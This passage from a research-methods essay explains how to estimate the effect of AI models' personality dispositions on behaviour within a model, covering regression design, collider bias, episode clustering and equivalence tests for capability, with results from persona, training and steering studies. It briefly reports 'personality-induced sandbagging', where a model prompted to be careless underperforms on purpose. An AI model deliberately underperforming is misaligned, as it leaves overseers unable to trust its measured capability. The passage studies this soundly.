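Here Y is a variant's behaviour, D is its disposition score and α(model) is a separate intercept for each base model. The intercept absorbs everything a base model's variants share, including their capability, so β comes only from differences between variants of the same model. You get the same β if you subtract each model's average score and average behaviour from those of its variants, then fit one line to the results. If β is 0.5, a variant that scores 10 points higher cooperates 5 points more.

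With only a base model and one altered variant, the slope is a simple ratio:

ratio = (Y altered − Y base) / (D altered − D base)

With more variants, the regression and the ratio can differ. The regression uses every difference in score between variants, including those due to measurement noise, which flatten the slope. If a fifth of the within-model variance in scores is noise, a true slope of 0.5 is estimated as 0.4. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over all the variants at each dose before they take the ratio. Economists call this instrumental variables, with the dose as the instrument. It works badly when the dose barely changes the score. If cooperation rises by 5 points and the score by 2, give or take 2, the ratio could be anything from 1.25 upwards.

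A control variant makes the ratio more trustworthy. Suppose the target variant gains 12 points of score and 8 of cooperation, while a control variant that went through the same procedure gains 2 points of score and 3 of cooperation. The raw ratio of cooperation to score is 8/12, or 0.67. Subtracting the control's gains leaves 5/10, or 0.5. The subtraction removes the procedure's general effects, but not side effects specific to the trait.

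Results from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, show how much the ratio can depend on the manipulation. They used DPO, and separately prompts, to push small open models towards "Thinking" or "Feeling" on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality questionnaire. Thinking stresses logic and consistency, and Feeling stresses personal values and other people. In one task, a model saw one past reward from one machine and three from another, then chose which machine to use. The unaltered Llama 3.2 3B gave the Feeling answer to 63.0% of the questionnaire items and chose the machine with less evidence 74.3% of the time. The shifts from those levels, in percentage points, give these ratios:

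| Manipulation | Shift in Feeling score | Shift in choosing the machine with less evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towards Thinking | −23.9 | +9.9 | −0.41 |
| Training towards Feeling | +19.6 | −43.0 | −2.19 |
| Prompt for Thinking | −54.3 | +4.3 | −0.08 |

The largest ratio is about 28 times the smallest, whereas the ratios would differ only by noise if the Feeling score had one fixed effect on the choice. Percentages have less room to move near 0 and 100, which explains some of the gap. Converting both measures to log-odds allows for this, but the resulting ratios of −0.63, −1.80 and −0.08 still differ more than twentyfold. The score is also fairly noisy because it rests on only 46 questions, but the gap between the prompt and the Feeling training looks too large for noise alone to explain.

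### When the ratio is the effect of the disposition

The ratio always describes what a manipulation did. Reading it as the effect of the disposition requires that capability stayed the same, that the manipulation had no other route to the behaviour, and that the score means the same thing in every variant. A lost ability is itself another route, but it is common enough to need tests of its own. If β is the true effect of the disposition and the score tracks the disposition faithfully, then

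ratio = β + (change in behaviour by other routes) / (change in score)

A side effect of a given size distorts the ratio more when the manipulation changes the score less. Suppose β is 0.5 and a manipulation raises the score by 10, which adds 5 points of cooperation. If it also makes the model worse at following the rules of the game, and this lowers cooperation by 3 points, the ratio is (5 − 3)/10, or 0.2. A gentler version that raises the score by only 4 but has the same side effect gives (2 − 3)/4, or −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

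Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, uses an account of causation on which X causes Y if Y would change under some intervention on X that affects Y only through X. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on psychological variables rarely meet this standard. They are typically "fat-handed" (they change several variables at once) and "soft" (they push a variable without fixing its value). For example, someone who reduces a patient's negative thoughts to see whether anxiety falls will probably change other things about the patient too.

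Softness does little harm to the ratio, because the ratio divides by the shift that actually occurred. Fat-handedness does more harm, because it adds the extra term in the formula above. Every method of altering a model is fat-handed to some degree. For example, each of the Big Five adapters changed traits other than its target.

Eronen adds that researchers can't easily tell how much else a psychological intervention changed, because their measurements of the other variables are also unreliable. This problem is smaller for AI models, because researchers can restore the base model exactly, compare the variant with an identical untreated copy, and run hundreds of other tests on the variant without fatigue affecting the results. They still can't test for side effects they haven't thought of.

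Using several manipulations helps to separate the possible routes. A perturbation graph maps which variables change after an intervention on each of the others. In the example from *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021), s causes u and u causes t, so intervening on s changes both u and t. Here, s corresponds to the dose, u to the disposition and t to the behaviour. That experiment can't establish a chain by itself, because the same changes would appear if the dose affected disposition and behaviour separately. Separate effects would be less likely if training, prompting and steering all gave similar ratios, since each method would need side effects in the same proportion to its score shift, but the ratios in the Llama results differ.

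#### Does the score mean the same thing in every variant?

The condition on the score concerns measurement. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Tests are commonly judged instead by their correlations with other measures. By the paper's definition, a large β doesn't prove that a test measures a disposition, because score and behaviour might both depend on how literally a variant follows instructions. A small β doesn't prove the test invalid either, since the disposition may not affect behaviour in that task.

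This definition calls for an experiment in which researchers change the attribute and see whether the score follows. In a within-model study, they can change the attribute only through the weights, the text or the activations, and changing any of these can alter the score without altering the attribute. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used for Thinking tells the model to use an "MBTI Thinking (T) preference", and they then test the model with an MBTI questionnaire. The model could do well on the questionnaire by matching its answers to the label. This may be why the prompt moved the score more than twice as far as the Thinking training did but moved the choice of machine less than half as far.

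A single score can also cover several attributes. Eronen gives the example of "impaired concentration" in patients, which may mean going blank, having intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic, each with different causes and effects. *Constructed measures and causal inference* argues that whatever produces the effects attributed to a psychological score will generally have more than one dimension. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* examines a similar ambiguity in medicine. Total cholesterol combines types of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so raising it by 10 points has no single effect on health. A cooperativeness score might rise because a variant gives more weight to its partner's payoff, expects the partner to cooperate, or agrees to whatever anyone proposes. Variants with equal scores could behave very differently once a partner starts to cheat.

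Mukherjee and colleagues found direct evidence that equal scores on one test can imply different scores on another. When they trained only the first three layers of each model, the slope from unsafe medical advice to unsafe DIY advice was 0.63 on the probit scale. When they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. Suppose two variants start with unsafe DIY rates of 30%, and training raises their unsafe medical rates from 50% to 84%. The DIY rate would rise to 54% with the steeper slope and 44% with the shallower one. A tester who saw only the medical rates couldn't tell the variants apart.

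Finally, β is a single number, so the regression assumes that each extra point of score has the same effect on behaviour at every level. The theory in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that personality scores respond linearly to changes in the activations only up to a certain size. Effects can also depend on other influences on the model, such as a prompt. In the machine task, Feeling training lowered Llama's choice of the machine with less evidence by 43 points without a prompt, but by only 12.3 points when both the trained and the unaltered model had the Thinking prompt. Researchers should therefore plot behaviour against score at several doses, and treat β as the slope over the range and conditions they tested.

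### When slopes within and between models disagree

The separate intercepts matter most when the relationship within each model has the opposite sign from the relationship between models. For example, three base models might have disposition scores of 40, 50 and 60 and cooperation rates of 80%, 60% and 40%. Researchers make two variants of each, one scoring 10 points lower and one 10 points higher. In every model, a 10-point change in score moves cooperation by 5 percentage points in the same direction.

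| | Lowered score | Base model | Raised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 30 → 75% | 40 → 80% | 50 → 85% |
| **Model B** | 40 → 55% | 50 → 60% | 60 → 65% |
| **Model C** | 50 → 35% | 60 → 40% | 70 → 45% |

Within each model, the slope is +0.5. Between the base models it is −2, so each extra 10 points of score goes with 20 points less cooperation. A regression that pools all nine rows with a single intercept gives a slope of −0.75. This is an average of the other two slopes, weighted by how much of the variation in score is within models and how much is between them. Here the two amounts are equal, so the pooled slope is (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75.

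The pooled slope therefore depends partly on how far the researchers chose to move the scores. It would have been zero if they had moved them by 20 points instead of 10, and −1.5 if they had moved them by 5. The regression with separate intercepts gives a slope of +0.5 in all three cases.

The two slopes are compatible. The more capable models might, for instance, score higher on the questionnaire but cooperate less for some other reason. A developer who wants a more cooperative version of model B should use the slope of +0.5 and raise its score. A buyer who has to pick one of the three unaltered models should use the slope of −2 and take A, which has the lowest score.

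Psychologists face the same problem when they use differences between people to draw conclusions about changes within a person. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that a measurement model for differences between people doesn't by itself support causal conclusions about any individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) adds that a person's position on such a scale is relative, so someone can fall by one standard deviation on general intelligence because they get worse or because everyone else improves. He concedes that a purely relative reading is unsatisfying, and that research into the causes of intelligence or depression makes little sense under it.

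When researchers express a model's score in standard deviations from a panel's average, adding models to the panel can change the score even though the model itself hasn't changed. A within-model study should therefore use a scale that doesn't depend on the other models tested, such as the share of questions a variant answers in a given way.

### Adjusting for a change in capability

Suppose a test shows that the manipulation lowered capability by a few points. Adding each variant's capability score to the regression can introduce bias, because the manipulation caused the change in capability. Researchers make this adjustment when they compare different models because capability is then a source of differences in both disposition score and behaviour.

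In a hypothetical example, a manipulation raises the disposition score by 10 points and cooperation by 5. It also makes the model's answers wordier, so the marking software misses some correct ones and the capability score falls by 4 points. The wordiness doesn't affect cooperation. Variants also differ by chance between training runs in how carefully they follow instructions, and each extra point of care adds one point to both the capability score and cooperation.

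A plain comparison of altered and unaltered variants gives the right slope, 5/10 = 0.5. The adjusted regression in effect compares only variants with equal capability scores. The alteration lowered those scores by 4 points, so an altered variant can match an unaltered one only if it follows instructions 4 points more carefully. That extra care also adds 4 points to its cooperation, which widens the cooperation gap from 5 points to 9 and gives a slope of 9/10 = 0.9.

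Statisticians call this collider bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups at equal values of a variable generally has no causal meaning if the treatment has changed that variable. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises researchers, as a rule, not to control for anything the treatment may have affected.

Leaving capability out of the regression can also be wrong. If the manipulation makes the model worse at the task, the unadjusted slope mixes the effect of that loss with the effect of the disposition. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) splits the effect of adjustment into two parts. One comes from blocking the route through the adjusted variable, which is what someone interested only in the disposition wants. The other is unintended bias of the kind in the example. Researchers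 can't tell from a capability score how large each part is.

Economists face the same dilemma with control variables that the treatment may affect. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) finds both usual practices hard to justify, because including such a variable assumes that the treatment didn't affect it, and dropping it assumes that it doesn't affect how the outcome would have developed without treatment. In a within-model study, it is better to choose a dose that leaves capability unchanged. If that isn't possible, researchers can compare the variant with a control that has lost the same ability for another reason, such as one steered with a random vector. They can also report the slope with and without adjusting for capability, which at least shows how much the adjustment changes it. The base model's capability before the manipulation doesn't raise this problem, and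 α(model) already absorbs it.

### Why more episodes add little

Running an altered model through another thousand episodes is usually cheap, so a study can easily collect a very large number of them. Episodes from one variant are not independent, however, because they share whatever is peculiar to that variant, including the accidents of its training run. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this as the share of the variance between episodes that comes from differences between variants made in the same way. If n episodes come in equal groups of m per variant, they carry the information of

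n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent episodes. With 200 episodes from one variant and ρ = 0.2, this is 200/40.8, or about 5. Running 10,000 episodes doesn't help, because the figure for a single variant can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 5. Spreading the original 200 episodes over 20 variants gives 200/2.8, or about 71.

If a model cooperates in about half of its episodes, treating 200 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Accounting for the fact that they all come from the same trained variant raises it to about 23 points, so an apparent effect of 10 points could easily be due to chance variation in one training run.

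For trained variants, a new observation means repeating the training with a different random seed, and preferably with different examples. For a persona prompt, it means a new wording, and for a steering vector, a new set of contrasting replies. Liu and colleagues used a single seed for training and tested each condition on 4,160 versions of the machine problem. Those tests measure very precisely how those particular variants choose, but not how much a second training run would have differed, so chance may account for some of the gap between their ratios of −0.41 and −2.19.

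Answers are also grouped by question, since a variant may answer the same question many times and all variants usually answer the same set. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) worked out standard errors for language model tests that allow for such grouping. These can be more than three times as large as the usual standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

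The number of base models also limits the precision of the estimate, because the slope varies between them. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested them on medicine, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. If slopes vary across models with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over five models has a standard error of about 0.09, even with unlimited variants and episodes for each model.

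With ρ = 0.2 and the total variance between episodes set to 1, the variance of one variant's average over m episodes is 0.2 + 0.8/m. It falls from 1 with a single episode to 0.24 with 20, and can never go below 0.2. So after the first few dozen episodes, researchers should usually spend the rest of their budget on another seed or another base model.

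## Does capability really stay constant?

Training that changes a model's disposition usually leaves its benchmark scores almost unchanged. Persona prompts tend to lower them by a few points, and direct changes to the activations can lower them much further. These scores measure capability imperfectly. Some of the benchmarks could hardly have detected a loss, and a model can score lower because it stops using an ability it still has.

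### After training

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on malicious replies to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers on other topics too, but their accuracy on MMLU hardly changed. Training the same base models on bad advice that expressed no particular character lowered their accuracy across subjects.

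Liu and colleagues tested their Thinking and Feeling variants of four small models on ARC-Easy (multiple-choice school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K. Of the 24 changes from the base model, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. The other two were on BoolQ with Llama 3.2 3B, where the Thinking variant lost 2.25 points and the Feeling variant gained 1.65. The table compares these changes with the effect of giving the unaltered model a persona prompt, except for Llama 3.1 8B, for which Liu and colleagues have no prompt results.

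| Change in accuracy (points) | ARC-Easy, trained | ARC-Easy, prompted | BoolQ, trained | BoolQ, prompted | GSM8K, trained | GSM8K, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B, Thinking** | −0.55 | −3.70 | −2.25 | −0.80 | −0.69 | −1.54 |
| **Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling** | −0.15 | −5.65 | +1.65 | +0.20 | −0.85 | −1.85 |
| **Qwen2.5 3B, Thinking** | −0.20 | −1.95 | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.54 | −0.31 |
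| **Qwen2.5 3B, Feeling** | −0.10 | −2.00 | −0.85 | −0.25 | +0.77 | −0.23 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, Thinking** | −0.05 | −0.85 | +0.20 | −4.05 | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B, Feeling** | −0.15 | −1.35 | −0.20 | −3.85 | −0.62 | −0.23 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, Thinking** | −0.05 | – | −0.05 | – | −0.08 | – |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, Feeling** | −0.85 | – | −0.40 | – | −1.15 | – |

Training appears to reduce accuracy much less than prompting here, but it also shifted the questionnaire answers much less. The unaltered Qwen2.5 7B gave the Feeling answer to 47.8% of the items. Training moved that figure to 41.3% or 56.5%, while the prompts moved it to 2.2% or 95.7%. Training strong enough to match the prompts' effect on the questionnaire might reduce accuracy more.

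### Under a persona prompt

Prompts lowered ARC-Easy accuracy in all six of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, by as much as 5.65 points. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a similar drop with prompts that tell a model it is an expert. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of the prompt and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. The larger drop with longer prompts fits that explanation, but it would also fit if adding any text lowered accuracy.

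The same prompts helped with some other tasks. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended replies, detailed expert personas raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by the same amount. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Models with more training in following system prompts gained more in refusals and lost more on MMLU. This complicates within-model studies, because the models that respond best to the manipulation may also be those whose capability changes most.

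A prompt that asks for carelessness lowers accuracy by a less certain amount. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told models to respond as someone extremely lazy, disorganised, negligent and careless, and compared this with a highly conscientious persona. Their results table gives average MMLU accuracy as 86.2% for the conscientious persona and 82.2% for the careless one. But their worked calculation of the effect size uses 84.6% and 70.0%, so the gap could be 4 points or nearly 15. Accuracy also varied more with the exact wording and with chance under the careless persona, with a typical standard deviation of 2.4 points instead of 0.6.

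Prompts can also change a disposition a great deal with little loss of knowledge. Fitz and colleagues combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism in one persona, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions of everyday morality by 26.4 points and its MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points.

### Under changes to activations

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three models as they wrote short answers to ten school assignments in science and English. They used vectors for seven traits, including evil, humour and optimism, and steered both towards and away from each one. GPT-5.2 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering towards a trait changed the average grade by 0.172 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B, where none of the 14 conditions differed significantly from no steering.

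This comparison doesn't establish that larger models keep their abilities better under steering, though they may. Wu and Henriksson multiplied every vector by 2 without first scaling the vectors to a common length. The steering could therefore have been weaker relative to the larger model's activations, in which case its dispositions may have changed less too. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, doesn't fit a simple trend with size. It has five times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, yet steering it towards evil lowered its grade by 0.443, more than steering towards any trait lowered Qwen3-4B's.

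In Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits also lowered the grades. Even the "serious" and "factual" directions, which should suit schoolwork, clearly lowered them. Since steering in either direction makes answers worse, it probably disrupts the model's normal processing regardless of the trait.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. They found neurons that are active more often in text showing a trait than in text showing its opposite. Then, as the model wrote, they boosted the neurons linked to the target trait and suppressed those linked to its opposite. They tested high and low versions of each Big Five trait, ten personas in all, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

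In Chen and colleagues' tests, all ten personas improved results on IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions. The gains, averaged over the four models, ranged from 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. All ten also lowered accuracy on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Low extraversion caused the largest fall, 39.5 points, which took the models' average score from 61.8% to about 22%. On MuSR, another test of multi-step reasoning, the direction of the effect varied more from model to model.

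Chen and colleagues attribute these changes to the personas because everything else was identical. But high and low extraversion both lowered BBH scores, so part of the damage must come from something they share, probably the interference with neurons. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons would have measured that part, but they report no such control. The size of the effect also depends on the trait. Averaged over models and benchmarks, scores for the high and low versions of extraversion differed by 11.7 points, compared with 4.0 for neuroticism.

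They also compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Effects on BBH and GSM8K were largest at 7 billion and almost down to noise at 14 billion, while effects on IFEval stayed large. This pattern is encouraging for studies of bigger models, but it rests on one 14-billion-parameter model, and the same manipulation strength may again amount to a weaker intervention in a larger network.

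### When a benchmark can't detect a loss

Before any manipulation, Qwen2.5 7B scored 15.5% on GSM8K in Liu and colleagues' tests and 81.6% in Chen and colleagues'. Qwen2.5 3B scored 11.5% and 66.2%, respectively. These gaps must come from how the two teams posed the questions and marked the answers, not from the models' mathematical ability. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a lenient rule for finding the answer in a reply.

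A score that low is a poor check on capability. If Liu and colleagues' procedure gave Qwen2.5 7B credit for only about a fifth of the questions it could solve (15.5/81.6 = 0.19), a variant that lost 5 points of real accuracy would score only about 1 point lower. The Feeling variant's measured change was −0.62 points, with a 95% interval from −1.46 to +0.23. At the same ratio, the lower end of that interval could reflect a real loss of nearly 8 points (1.46/0.19).

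Llama 3.2 3B scored 79.2%, but its result depends heavily on the marking rule. In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any number in the reply matched the right one, which gave the Thinking variant 78.5% and the Feeling variant 78.4%. When they counted only the final number, the scores fell to 35.0% and 13.1%. They don't report a final-number score for the unaltered Llama, so we can't tell how much of either drop came from the training. Software that acts on an agent's output is usually closer to the stricter rule, since it reads one value from one place.

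### Losing an ability or not using it

*Expressed capability* is the performance a model shows under given conditions, which can fall short of what it is able to do. Any loss from a persona prompt is a loss of expressed capability, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Fitz and colleagues call one form of this "personality-induced sandbagging", in which a model told to be careless performs worse than it could.

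A persona can impair an ability even when the character would presumably try hard to use it, so low effort can't explain every case. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the possible outcomes and got the question wrong when given a maths-expert persona.

Training changes the weights, so it may really remove an ability. One way to check is to try to restore the performance without changing the trained weights. Liu and colleagues' results happen to include such a test. Under the final-number rule, the Feeling variant's score on GSM8K rose from 13.1% to 55.6% with the Thinking prompt added and to 52.8% with the Feeling prompt added. Both prompts include an instruction to follow the required output format exactly, which probably explains the recovery. The variant could evidently solve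 many more problems than it got credit for without a prompt.

The wrong-advice training in Su and colleagues' study leaves the same ambiguity. The models trained this way may have lost knowledge, or they may have learned to give wrong answers to questions they could still answer correctly.

Steering falls between the two because it leaves the weights intact, but the added vector may block a computation while it is present. Wu and Henriksson found invented evidence, contradictions and stray planning notes in the steered answers, which look more like signs of interference than of low effort.

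To tell whether a variant has lost an ability or just isn't using it, researchers can keep the manipulation in place and ask the variant to set its character aside and answer as accurately as it can. They can also let it attempt each open-ended question several times, since a variant that sometimes reaches the right answer has at least part of the ability. If a model gets only 10% of four-option questions right, well below the 25% expected by chance, it must be able to recognise many of the correct answers in order to avoid them.

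Whether unused ability is a problem depends on the disposition under study. Low effort is part of low conscientiousness, so removing its effect would remove some of the trait. In a study of cooperativeness, low effort is a side effect. A negotiator that doesn't bother to work out what an offer is worth can make the same mistakes as one that can't, and either could look uncooperative. Researchers should therefore test each variant's capability twice, once under the exact manipulation used in the downstream task and once under the same manipulation while also pressing it to do its best.

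### What multiple-choice tests leave out

On MMLU and ARC-Easy, a model picks from a few listed options, and on BoolQ it answers yes or no. No later step depends on the answer. An agent has to work out what its options are, remember earlier results, write commands in an exact format and notice when something has gone wrong.

Small losses also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 61% of tasks with 50 steps. At 98% per step, it completes 36%. A 1-point drop in per-step accuracy can therefore greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes, even though a drop of that size on a multiple-choice test would count as constant capability.

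Liu and colleagues found a large change of this kind that did not show up in their benchmarks. One of their language tasks required a single label as the answer. The unaltered Llama 3.1 8B followed that format in 580 of 1,009 cases, the Thinking variant in 819 and the Feeling variant in only 77. In nearly all the other cases, the Feeling variant gave a label and then explained it. Yet it had lost at most 1.15 points on the three benchmarks. A human reader would hardly mind the explanations, but extra text can make a tool call fail. An experimenter who saw only the failed calls might attribute them to the Feeling disposition when the cause was the answer format.

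Changing a model's dispositions can harm its open-ended work without harming its factual answers. In Wu and Henriksson's study, steering Qwen3-4B changed grades by an average of 0.070 on science assignments and 0.261 on English ones, which ask for interpretation and argument. For Qwen3-32B, the changes were 0.010 and 0.105, so testing it only on science would have shown almost no effect.

None of the results above comes from a task with tools, so they aren't direct evidence of whether an altered model can still plan and act. A better check is a version of the downstream task in which disposition shouldn't affect the result. Before a cooperation game, researchers can ask each variant to explain the rules, calculate the payoffs and name the move that earns the group the most. They can then have it play a version in which the selfish and cooperative moves are the same. They can give an agent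 with tools a job that has the same tools and number of steps but only one right outcome and no temptation. Yadav and colleagues did something similar when they automated one half of the exchange in their information-sharing game. If variants differ on such a check, a difference in the real task may have little to do with disposition.

### How to show that capability stayed the same

Studies often treat capability as constant because the measured change was not statistically significant. But a test with too few questions will miss even a large loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't establish equivalence.

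In an *equivalence test*, researchers need evidence that capability stayed about the same before they can claim it did. They first choose a margin, the largest change they are willing to ignore. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a larger gain. With each test at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

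When both versions of a model answer the same n questions, the interval depends on how many answers change. Let b be the number that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a variant answers 2,000 questions and about 6% of the answers change, 66 from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 11/2,000, or 0.55 points, and the standard error is also 0.55 points. The 90% interval for the change extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about −1.45 to +0.35 points. It includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant. But it also extends below −1, so the variant fails a test of whether capability stayed the same to within 1 point.

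The same drop can be estimated more precisely when fewer answers change. Llama's Thinking variant lost 0.55 points on 2,000 ARC-Easy questions, and the interval Liu and colleagues report implies that only about 2% of its answers changed. That gives a 90% interval of about −1.05 to −0.05 points, which narrowly fails a 1-point margin but easily passes a 2-point one.

Of the trained variants' 24 results, 11 pass with a 1-point margin, none of them on GSM8K, and 19 pass with a 2-point margin. The evidence that training preserved these scores is therefore good to within about 2 points and much weaker to within 1. A loss can also be real but small enough to ignore. The Feeling variant of Qwen2.5 3B lost 0.85 points on BoolQ, with a 95% interval from −1.40 to −0.35, which excludes zero but stays inside a 2-point margin.

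Some benchmarks have too few questions to test for a strict margin. In the Thinking variant of Llama 3.1 8B, about 8% of GSM8K answers changed. At that rate, with 1,300 questions, even a measured difference of zero would have an interval of about ±1.3 points, so the variant could not have passed a test with a 1-point margin. If there is no true difference, researchers need about 5,100 questions for an 80% chance of passing when 6% of answers change, and about 1,700 when 2% change.

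The margin should depend on how much a loss of ability could distort the behaviour under study. Suppose each point of lost accuracy lowers cooperation by at most half a point, and the manipulation changes cooperation by 5 points. Lost ability could then account for up to a tenth of the effect with a 1-point margin and up to two-fifths with a 4-point margin. Each relevant ability needs its own test, because an average can hide opposite changes like the gains on IFEval and losses on BBH. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so a claim about a training method also needs variants from several training runs.

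## Do questionnaire scores predict what the altered model does?

Questionnaire scores only partly predict what the altered model does. When researchers train a personality preference into a model, its questionnaire answers and its decisions tend to change together. A persona prompt can change the questionnaire answers much more, but the decisions don't reliably change to match. A score can therefore predict behaviour across variants made by one method but lose most of its predictive value when the comparison includes variants made by another.

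### Personas that show in the questionnaire but not in behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested persona prompts on twelve models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One persona was agreeable, and the other was self-regulated, meaning good at self-control and at pursuing goals. Each came in three formats from earlier research. The models filled in Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires, then did a task that the persona should affect if models resemble people.

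Han and colleagues tested the agreeable persona for sycophancy. The model answered moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, then saw each one again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers counted how often it switched. They tested the self-regulated persona with the Columbia Card Task, a standard test of risk-taking in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.

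They then tried to infer from each measure whether the persona was in place. The values in the table, converted from their logistic regressions, show how much the odds of a persona multiply when a measure rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means the measure gives no information, and the ranges cover the three formats.

| Persona | Matching questionnaire score | Behaviour in the task |
|---|---|---|
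| **Agreeable** | 37 to 81 | 0.95 to 1.38 (sycophancy) |
| **Self-regulated** | 9 to 18 | 0.87 to 1.22 (risk-taking) |

Questionnaire scores easily reveal the persona, while sycophancy reveals it only weakly and inconsistently, and risk-taking doesn't reveal it at all. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the questionnaire regressions included all six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones included a single measure, but that difference can hardly explain so wide a gap.

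This design doesn't estimate how much behaviour changes per point of score, which is what a user of the questionnaire would want to know. It also pools the twelve models, so if a persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the pooled coefficient could be near zero even though every model had changed.

Han and colleagues also looked for links between scores and behaviour in models given no special persona. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in human research, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did better, with 82% of its associations in the human direction. This part of the study is less informative, because an unaltered model's score varies only with the sampling settings and small changes to a default prompt, which leaves little variation to predict from. *Rethinking Psychometric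 Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, points to another weakness of such studies, which ran the questionnaire and the task in separate sessions linked only by matching settings.

A weak link between questionnaire scores and behaviour would not be unique to models. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a finding that people's self-reports correlate with their behaviour in tests of the same trait at only about 0 to 0.20, below the 0.30 that Zhao and colleagues used as their human benchmark. At those correlations, a questionnaire explains at most 4% of the variation in a behavioural task, so a model's questionnaire could match a human's and still be nearly useless for forecasting.

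### Trained preferences that show in decisions

Liu and colleagues found much larger effects with the Thinking and Feeling variants described earlier. Their benchmark, SPACE, has three levels of task. In the first, a model interprets something, for example by judging whether an indirect reply means yes or no. In the second, it makes a decision alone, and in the third it responds to another party.

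In Llama 3.2 3B, the two variants differed clearly on four of the tasks. The Thinking variant chose the machine with fewer past observations 84.2% of the time, while the Feeling variant chose it 31.3% of the time. When another speaker recommended a film, the Feeling variant asked for more information in 74.8% of cases and the Thinking variant in 5.9%. The Thinking variant accepted 39.0% of travel proposals and the Feeling variant 18.8%. In choices between two lotteries, the Feeling variant took the one with the more variable payoff 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the Thinking variant.

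The effect size varied between models. On the machine task, the gap between the Thinking and Feeling variants was 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 17.5 for Qwen2.5 3B and 6.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the lotteries, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, at 22.6 points. Across these four tasks and four models, 11 of the 16 differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3.2 3B showed a significant difference on all four tasks, but Qwen2.5 7B did so only on the machine task. In some cases, the two variants made identical choices. Llama 3.1 8B always took the faster and more expensive route in a transport task, and both Llama models always took the earlier of two payments.

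These results show that the training changed decisions. They are weaker evidence that a Thinking–Feeling score predicts decisions, because the meanings of the two preferences don't imply which way most of the changes should go. The Feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B wasn't consistently cautious either, since it preferred the better-tested machine but the more variable lottery.

These effects may not be specific to the thinking or feeling preference. Liu and colleagues also trained variants on the other three Myers-Briggs dimensions: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, and judging or perceiving. In all three models they tested this way, the introverted, intuitive and perceiving variants called more replies "unclear" and asked for more information than their opposites, as the Feeling variants mostly had. In Llama 3.2 3B, the introverted variant asked for more information 89.9%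 of the time and the extraverted one 17.6%. For intuition and sensing, the figures were 95.0% and 1.7%. Training on four supposedly different preferences thus produced much the same change, perhaps because one side of each training set has a more tentative style.

#### What survives an opposing instruction

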